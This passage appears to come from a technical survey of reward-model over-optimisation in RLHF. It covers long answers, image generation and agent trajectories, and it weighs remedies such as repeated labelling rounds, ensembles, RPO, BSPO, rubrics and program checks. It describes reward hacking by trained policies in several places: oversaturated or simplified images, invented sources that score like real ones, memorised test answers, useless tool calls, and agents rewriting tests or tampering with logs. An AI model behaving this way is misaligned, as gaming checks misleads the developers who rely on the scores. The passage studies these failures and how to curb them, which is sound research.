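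Huang and colleagues describe inserting one error per 1,000 tokens, to keep the density of errors constant. But their total of 7,200 pairs is exactly what they would get by making a separate pair for each error:

$$100 \times (1+2+\dots+8) \times 2 = 7{,}200$$

The final factor is the number of errors in each pair. If each pair contained just one error, it made up a smaller share of the longer answers, which makes the reward model's steady accuracy more impressive. If each long answer contained several errors, the reward model had more chances to detect one, which could hide a decline in its ability to detect any particular error.

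The same researchers also split 30,000 labelled pairs into four groups by response length and trained separate reward models on each. Models that output a score did about equally well whichever group they were trained on, while those that wrote verdicts did better after training on longer responses. Labels on long responses were therefore at least as useful as labels on short ones. The researchers did not also vary the number of labels, so the experiment does not show how many each length requires. The labels came from other language models and, for mathematics, from checking the answers.

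On the full benchmark, where responses average about 3,000 tokens, the 22 leading models in the paper scored on average only about 1.5 points lower than on RewardBench 2. This comparison is rough, partly because the paper gives one Skywork model a RewardBench 2 score of 74.5, whereas Malik and colleagues report 84.1. The long-form mathematics questions also have only two options, which makes guessing easier, and preferred responses are 17% longer on average, which helps any model that favors longer responses.

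Long inputs cause more trouble than long outputs in some of these tests. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had reward models that write verdicts compare two answers to a question about a document. One model was nearly 100% accurate when the document had fewer than 1,000 tokens, but all four tested models fell below 50% at around 4,000. The answers did not have to be any longer, so the decline did not require a larger output space. The models often ignored the document, gave verdicts in an unusable format or contradicted their own explanations. Training on long documents raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the full benchmark from 31.3 to 43.9, slightly above that of a 72-billion-parameter model without this training.

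The difficulty depends on the kind of judgement as well as the length. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models compare two records of what an AI system remembered while working through 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the better record in 87% of long writing tasks but only 68% of long conversations, although both covered the same range of lengths.

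### Whether people agree less about long answers

If people found long responses much harder to judge, they should disagree about them more. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons of AI-written research reports, each judged by three experts. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, close to the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues found among labellers of ordinary chatbot responses. Agreement depended on the subject. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

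*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), an earlier study, also found no simple decline in agreement between experts as answers got longer. Experts agreed most about history, the subject with the longest and most complex answers, where answers written by people averaged 356 words.

None of these figures isolates the effect of length. The experts who judged research reports may have been more careful than Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, or had more time, which could offset the extra difficulty. Readers of long reports can also tire and judge by the introduction or layout, and they may then agree with one another without having checked the content. Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that it falls when the systems are close in quality and rises when researchers keep only a strong,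 a middling and a weak system.

Longer text also contains more mistakes. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), about 94.5% of the claims in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 90.5% in biographies of around 500 words. If both had the same number of claims per word, the longer biographies would have nearly nine times as many false claims. A reward model may get worse on longer responses simply because there are more claims to check, even if the policy could write only a few different biographies.

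### Images that converge on one style

Images have a far larger output space than text. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 786,000 colour values, each with 256 levels, so there are roughly $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible images. Diffusion and flow models create images by refining random noise over many steps. In 2023, Black and colleagues adapted reinforcement learning to diffusion models by treating each refinement step as an action. More recent methods such as Flow-GRPO apply GRPO to groups of images made from the same prompt.

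Over-optimisation is often visible at a glance. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists artefacts and oversaturated colours among the signs that appear late in training, while the reward is still rising. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained on a wide range of rewards produced unrealistic images full of artefacts.

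The reward model affects what kind of damage occurs and when. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), training on the reward model HPSv2 made images severely oversaturated from around step 160, even as their scores kept rising. Training on another, UnifiedReward, gave images an unnatural dark style, and its problems appeared later. The paper attributes the difference to how close together the scores were within each group of images, since GRPO magnifies small differences in score, including mistaken ones. Comparing images in pairs, instead of scoring each separately, kept quality from collapsing during prolonged training.

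Other rewards come from programs that read text or count objects, and policies exploit these too. *GDRO* (2026) shows Flow-GRPO making lettering larger, bolder and straighter so that the text-reading program could recognise it, while other parts of the scene disappeared. *ReNFT* (2026) found that another method, NFT, produced plain white backgrounds on prompts asking for a certain number of objects, which made the objects easier to separate and count. These failures arose because the programs measured only part of what a user would want, not because people had labelled too few images.

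Researchers also measure the loss of variety directly. *GARDO* (2025) represents each image as a vector $e_i$ and averages the cosine distance over all pairs in a group:

$$\mathrm{Div} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i\ne j}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}\right)$$

This diversity measure is 0 if all the vectors point in the same direction. A low value means the images are alike, but a policy could produce 24 nearly identical good pictures, so *Reward Score Matching* (2026) plots diversity against reward. Its method's trade-off between the two was no worse than that of the methods it built on, so higher rewards do not always require an unusually large loss of variety.

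*DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes the nearly identical faces and viewpoints it found to scoring each image separately, which gives an image no credit for differing from the rest of its group. *ReNFT* later found signs of reward exploitation in DiverseGRPO's images, including a recurring colour tone and a tendency to show a single female subject. ReNFT's repair method restored a variety of scenes and styles without returning the model to its original state, and the paper concludes that the missing kinds of image had been "compressed, not deleted".

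A recurring colour or a blank background is a simple change that affects many images at once, so the policy did not have to search the $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible images for a rare one that the reward model overrated. These failures fit the earlier analysis of shared errors.

Images seem to over-optimise more readily than text, but their larger output space may not be the reason, because the two differ in other ways. People notice oversaturated colours immediately, whereas they have to check a confident false claim. The reward models, policies and penalties also differ. A fairer experiment would train the same image model at several resolutions with the same labels and reward. Varying the length of a video would be a similar test, since each added frame multiplies the number of possible outputs even though neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The image experiments above change the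 reward or the training method, so they cannot show the effect of increasing only the resolution or the number of frames.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent's output is a trajectory, which may include messages, searches, commands and their results. Judging one often means checking whether each step was justified by what the agent knew at the time. Tang and colleagues consider it infeasible at scale for people to label research trajectories with more than 10,000 tokens.

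In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,171 trajectory pairs. A panel of language models supplied the preferences, and two people independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, on the same 0-to-1 scale, was 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests but 0.71 for complex planning. The table shows the average length of the preferred trajectories and the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which scores each trajectory separately, and of GPT-5, which compares the two trajectories in a pair. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

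| Task | Average tokens | 70B reward model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one turn, easy | 1,186 | 79.9% | 83.9% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 1,219 | 58.5% | 84.8% |
| Irrelevant or missing tools | 1,363 | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| Planning, several turns, easy | 3,405 | 70.3% | 64.0% |
| Planning, one turn, hard | 4,340 | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| Recovering from errors | 4,545 | 69.8% | 69.4% |
| Planning, several turns, hard | 6,523 | 65.0% | 45.8% |

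Across the seven tasks, the correlation between average trajectory length and accuracy is −0.89 for GPT-5 but −0.04 for the reward model. Neither figure isolates the effect of length, because there are only seven tasks and they also differ in content. Still, refusals were among the shortest trajectories, and the reward model did worst on them, probably because it had trouble telling a good refusal from unsafe help.

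Wang and colleagues report that accuracy stays fairly stable below 4,000 tokens of input and drops sharply above 32,000, where several judges do worse than chance. The drop is steepest for language models that read both trajectories at once, which doubles the amount of text. No single trajectory in the benchmark reaches 30,000 tokens, so inputs above 32,000 must combine two and are probably rare. When trajectories are grouped by number of turns, accuracy is low for short ones, highest for those of medium length, and lower again for the longest.

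The judges' mistakes also make undeserved reward easy to earn. Some judges preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to agents that answered directly. Others gave credit for retrying a failed command, even when the agent repeated exactly the same command. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to take useless actions, and it would not need an especially long trajectory to do so.

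When a program can check the result, developers can avoid judging the whole trajectory. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reduces the judgment to whether the task succeeded and whether each step was correct. A yes-or-no outcome is easier to use as a reward than a comparison of two long recordings. But an agent can take harmful steps and still earn that reward, and if no program can check the result, a reward model still has to judge it.

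Judging a longer trajectory need not take proportionally more work. *SeekJudge* (2026) uses an agent to ask questions about a recorded trajectory and look for evidence. The number of tool calls the agent made grew only slowly with the trajectory's length. A judge that can find the relevant steps does not have to examine every step equally closely.

### Raw size or difficulty of judging

The two tests that vary length most directly, both by Huang and colleagues, give little support to the idea that output size itself causes the difficulty. Their ordinary reward model stayed about as accurate on much longer answers, and labels on long responses were no less useful for training such models. None of the experiments above tests whether larger outputs over-optimise sooner, because none changes output size alone and measures how far a policy can be optimised before its true reward falls.

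The difficulty of judging and the novelty of the behaviour explain the results better than output size does. Ibarz and colleagues kept the games the same and found that the agent exploited the learned reward when the labels stopped covering its new behaviour. In *LongRM*, judges failed as the document grew, even when the answers they judged did not get longer. Size can still matter indirectly, because a long report usually contains more claims to check and a long task gives an agent more chances to reach situations that no labeller has seen.

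To separate these effects, researchers could ask for the same ten facts in answers of 200 and 2,000 tokens, filling the longer ones with harmless text, and train a policy against a reward model for each length. If output size itself were responsible, the reward model for longer answers should need more labels and its policy should over-optimise sooner, even when labellers see the ten facts highlighted. If the effort of finding the facts were responsible, highlighting them should remove most of the difference between the two lengths.

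## Countermeasures and how well they work

If unfamiliar responses and difficult judgements do more harm than response length, developers need to keep the reward accurate on the responses the policy generates, or limit the policy to responses that the reward scores accurately, rather than shrink the output space.

### New comparisons in repeated rounds

The most direct remedy for poor coverage is to label the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. *Llama 2* reports that as the model improved, its responses became harder to tell apart and the share of near-ties rose sharply. Labels on near-ties carry little information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label conveys about 0.16 bits when the rewards differ by 1, but only 0.007 bits when they differ by 0.2.

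Meta ran six rounds of feedback collection and training for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes pairing responses from two different models for comparison and writing harder prompts as the model improved. Annotators sometimes edited the better response, which produced three ranked responses instead of two. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

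Neither of Meta's accounts isolates the benefit of the extra rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured it in a simulation with four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better response in each pair. A new 70-million-parameter reward model learned from these choices, and PPO trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

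Over-optimisation became milder with each round. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell below zero for first-round policies but stayed above zero for the later policies that restarted from the reference policy. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. In every round, the proxy and gold reward distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough.

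Pooling also gave the reward model four times as much data by the last round, so its advantage could come from quantity alone. But two other methods also did much better than the first round while keeping the training set the same size, which suggests that it matters which responses people label, as well as how many. The main experiments did not compare four rounds of labeling with 4,000 labels collected at the start, which would be a fairer test of fresh labels.

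The most reliable starting point for each round was the reference policy. Policies that continued from the previous round's result could not recover once they had over-optimised, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their responses had become less varied, which probably left PPO with few better ones to reinforce. Starting partway between the old and new policies helped on average, but it did not rescue the runs that had deteriorated most.

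The simulation favours relabelling because the gold model is right by definition. Real labellers may keep choosing padded or flattering answers in every round. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators can adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots.

### Choosing what to label

Developers can also get more from each label by choosing pairs carefully. Suppose that several equally plausible reward models predict probabilities $p_i$ that a labeller will choose the first response. The expected information in the label about which model is right is

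$$I = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(p_i)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction, $k$ is the number of models and $h$ is the binary entropy function. If two models predict 90% and 10%, the label is worth 0.53 bits. If both predict 50%, it is worth nothing, even though nobody can guess the answer. Useful pairs are therefore those on which the models disagree, and these are often not the near-ties.

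In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge the clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and found that this made results worse on some tasks. An ensemble's disagreement is only a rough measure of the reward model's uncertainty, and choosing clips this way can favor unusual ones that have little bearing on the final policy.

*RLTHF* (2025) saves human effort by starting with labels from a language model. A reward model trained on these labels produces a curve of reward differences across the dataset, which developers use to choose pairs for people to check. They then repeat the checked pairs in the training data to give them more influence, retrain the model, and use the new curve to choose different pairs. Repeating the checked pairs too many times can make the reward model overfit to those few examples.

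Another approach changes which responses the policy generates for labelling. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO, 2024) adds a term to online DPO that encourages the policy to try responses unlike those of the reference policy. In theory, it can find a good policy with a reasonable number of comparisons even if the starting model rarely gives good responses. The guarantee still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, though later variants aim to remove it. Even with efficient use of labels, the search can require a lot of computation, since Foster and colleagues proved that the number of samples must grow as coverage gets worse.

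Exploration means sampling responses whose reward is uncertain, so it makes sense only if someone will label them. Without new labels, it is safer to avoid them. The pessimistic version of best-of-N does this by limiting how much weight any high score can have.

### Ensembles and cautious scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests two cautious ways of combining reward models. One takes the lowest score that any member of the ensemble gives. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

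$$R(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\hat r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Suppose five reward models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another response 2.5. The plain average favours the first response, 3 to 2.5, because of a single high score. Taking the lowest score favours the second, 2.5 to 2. So does the disagreement penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, which reduces the first response's score to 1.

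The researchers trained five reward models on the same 46,000 comparisons with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of these to imitate human disagreement. They then drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt and chose the highest-scoring one. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

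PPO was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid over-optimisation, which reduced performance considerably. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5 times during training on the plain average, but only about 20% when training penalised disagreement. This suggests that policies trained on the average were exploiting individual models' mistakes. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

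The label errors in this experiment were random, but people's errors often follow a pattern. All five reward models would learn that pattern, leaving no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles can share other mistakes too.

### Adding imitation to DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to combine into an ensemble, but it can still be cautious. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu and colleagues choose the policy that does best against an unfavourable reward:

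$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\Big\{\mathcal{L}(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on the comparisons, which keeps the unfavourable reward roughly consistent with people's choices. The baseline $\pi_{\text{base}}$ supplies responses that the data cover well, such as the preferred responses, and $\eta$ sets the degree of caution.

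Under certain conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. Maximising over the policy first turns the bracket into $\beta\log Z - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]$. Substituting DPO's formula for the reward then cancels $Z$, and up to a constant this leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

The second term is an ordinary supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate the preferred responses. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularized preference optimization (RPO).

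In the earlier counterexamples, DPO could move probability to an unlabelled response without changing its loss. The imitation term helps counter this because the shift makes the preferred response less likely, which the term penalises.

The upper bound on how far the learned policy falls short of a target policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The bound does not depend directly on the number of possible responses, but it grows with the square of a coefficient that measures how poorly the comparisons cover the target policy. It also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 14 for $R = 1$ and about 1.2 million for $R = 7$.

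RPO's measured gains over DPO were small. Liu and colleagues trained two families of 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-4 rated RPO's responses above DPO's 56% of the time in one family and 54% in the other. With 150 judgements each, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly better than an even split. RPO also scored slightly higher on two chatbot benchmarks. The clearest difference was during training, when DPO steadily lowered the probability of the responses that people had preferred, and RPO's imitation term reduced this decline.

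### Detecting unfamiliar tokens

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, but the reward model may be reliable in some regions further away and unreliable in others close by. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to model the reliable region directly, using a method called behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO).

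1. The reward model keeps its original next-token layer beside the new scoring layer. Training teaches this layer to predict the responses in the comparison data.
2. During reinforcement learning, the layer estimates how probable each of the policy's tokens would be in that data.
3. If the estimate is below 0.0001, the method flags the token as unsupported.
4. The value function's target after a flagged token becomes a constant lower than any real value, so PPO learns to avoid that token.

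Writing $\mu$ for the estimated token probability and $s$ for the text so far, the target for the value of choosing token $a$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{the usual target} & \text{if } \mu(a|s) > 0.0001\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Once the policy avoids flagged tokens, the other tokens have the same values as in ordinary training. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method keeps improving until it reaches the policy with the highest learned reward among those that use only supported tokens. The learned reward can be wrong, so the proof doesn't rule out mistakes on familiar responses.

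To test whether the flags identify unreliable scores, they compared each response from ordinary PPO training with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs without flagged tokens and 58.1% of pairs with them. In two repetitions, agreement was 71.6% without flagged tokens and 62.3% with them, then 74.8% and 59.0%. Flagged responses became more common during training, so part of the difference may arise because PPO had already selected later responses for undeserved high scores.

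The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes. With all three, the gold reward kept rising under BSPO, while most of the other methods over-optimised. Flagged tokens became much more common during ordinary training but stayed rare under BSPO. Another test used GPT-4o in place of human judges to compare each policy with the initial model at two points in training.

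| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

DPO and RPO did better than PPO in a separate comparison but beat BSPO only 26% and 30% of the time, respectively. Dai and colleagues suggest that the two methods are limited because they can't explore new responses.

The method could raise false alarms on long responses. If one in a thousand tokens of normal text fell below the threshold, 39% of 500-token responses would contain at least one flagged token. The penalty applies only to the flagged token instead of the whole response, which limits the effect of a false alarm. Thresholds from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ worked well, while $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$ slowed improvement.

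It could also miss unfamiliar responses made of familiar tokens. Some labelled responses in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data already contained lists, so each token of a new list might look normal. BSPO did avoid the related problem of overlong responses. Its responses stayed fairly concise, while PPO's approached the maximum length. Dai and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no response that the reward model can judge reliably.

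### Rubrics and judges that reason

The remedies so far keep a reward learned from comparisons. Developers can instead write down what makes a response good. A rubric lists criteria $c_i$, such as "gives a source for each claim", and a model judge usually decides whether a response meets them. A simple version adds them up with weights $w_i$:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,c_i(x,y)$$

In the earlier example, where long answers always had sources, a rubric can reward sources and ignore length, so nobody has to find comparisons that separate the two. People write each criterion once and the judge can apply it to any response, so a reward with ten criteria has only ten weights to set. Developers can also learn rubrics from human comparisons, as one 2026 project did for research reports, but then they again need enough of the right comparisons.

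The judge's mistakes remain. Suppose a judge can't tell real sources from invented ones, and meeting the criterion adds 0.5 to the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy changes its answers as follows.

| Answer | Reference policy | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Real sources | 10% | 79% |
| Invented sources | 2% | 16% |
| No sources | 88% | 5% |

Answers that cite real sources become far more common, but so do answers that cite invented ones. The ratio stays at five to one because both get the same reward.

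This qualifies the compression hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, because a tie in score alone does not make the ideal policy favor the worse response. A tie does harm when the responses that share a high score are worse on average than those they replace, or when training finds the bad ones more easily. Wang and colleagues expect training to find the bad ones more easily, because inventing a source takes less work than finding one. They also list hiding errors and complying selectively among the ways policies exploit rubrics and model judges.

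A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score could check whether a source exists and supports the claim. This uses more computation and doesn't always improve the judgement. In the earlier tests of long answers, GPT-4o, which wrote out its judgements, lost more accuracy as answers got longer than a reward model that only gave scores. Those tests used fixed responses, so they don't show how accurate a judge would be when scoring a policy trained to maximize its scores.

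### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model by comparing an answer with the correct one or running tests on code. The program doesn't have to generalise from labelled responses. If it compares numbers correctly, it does so however unfamiliar the answer is, so a larger output space doesn't make it less accurate.

People usually want more than the check measures. Let $v$ be 1 if a response passes and 0 if it fails, and write the true reward as $r^* = a v + u$, where $a$ is the value of passing and $u$ covers everything else. Training from the reference policy to a new policy $\pi$ then changes the true reward by

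$$a\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[v]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u]\big)$$

An automatic check controls only the qualities it measures. A program might pass its tests and still be insecure or impossible to maintain. Image models rewarded by a text-reading program lost other parts of the scene because the reward covered only the text.

The problem can get worse on harder tasks. Suppose a coding model, before training, passes the tests on an easy task with a real solution 20% of the time and with memorised test answers 1% of the time. The ideal policy passes almost every time, and about 95% of its passing programs are real solutions. If real solutions to a harder task appear only 0.1% of the time and memorised answers still appear 1% of the time, only about 9% of passing programs are real solutions. The policy solves the harder task more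 often than it did before training, but most of its failures now pass the tests.

Wang and colleagues note that outcome checks permit shortcuts such as guessing answers and inventing reasoning. An agent with enough access can also rewrite the tests or tamper with the logs, and passing then no longer shows even that it achieved the original outcome. But models don't always take shortcuts. When Yue and colleagues checked a trained model's rare successes in school mathematics by hand, nearly all rested on valid reasoning.

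Developers can add hidden tests, prevent the agent from editing them, or use a learned reward for qualities the tests don't cover. Using a learned reward brings back its errors, but only in part of the score. Scoring each token separately changes how quickly a policy learns from a reward, but not what the reward measures.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | New human work | Extra computation | What the policy may lose |
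|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rounds | comparisons in every round | a reward model and a training run per round | earlier progress, if each round restarts |
| Ensemble of five | none | training and running five reward models | good responses that divide the models |
| Strong KL penalty | none | very little | gains far from the reference policy |
| Imitation term in DPO | none | very little | responses better than the preferred ones |
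| BSPO | none | very little | good responses with rare wording |
| Rubric | writing criteria | running a judge on every response | qualities missing from the rubric |
| Program check | writing tests or answers | running the program | qualities missing from the tests |

Repeated rounds are the only one of these remedies that keeps adding new information about people's preferences, but they require a lot of computation. Wolf and colleagues pooled data over four rounds and trained their reward models on a total of 10,000 comparisons, counting repeats, of which only 4,000 were distinct. They also needed four PPO runs of 6,000 steps each to train the policies.

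Sampling many responses can take a lot of computing time, even without further training. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, writing and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or 42 minutes per prompt, for a divergence of 8.4 nats. This is feasible for an experiment but not for every question a chatbot receives.

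A strong KL penalty needs no labels and little computation, but it restricts how much reward the policy can gain under the square-root limit. It also penalizes changes that the reward model could judge correctly. Dai and colleagues found that BSPO's gold reward kept rising at divergences where policies with a KL penalty had already begun to get worse, so staying close to the reference policy had ruled out some real improvements.
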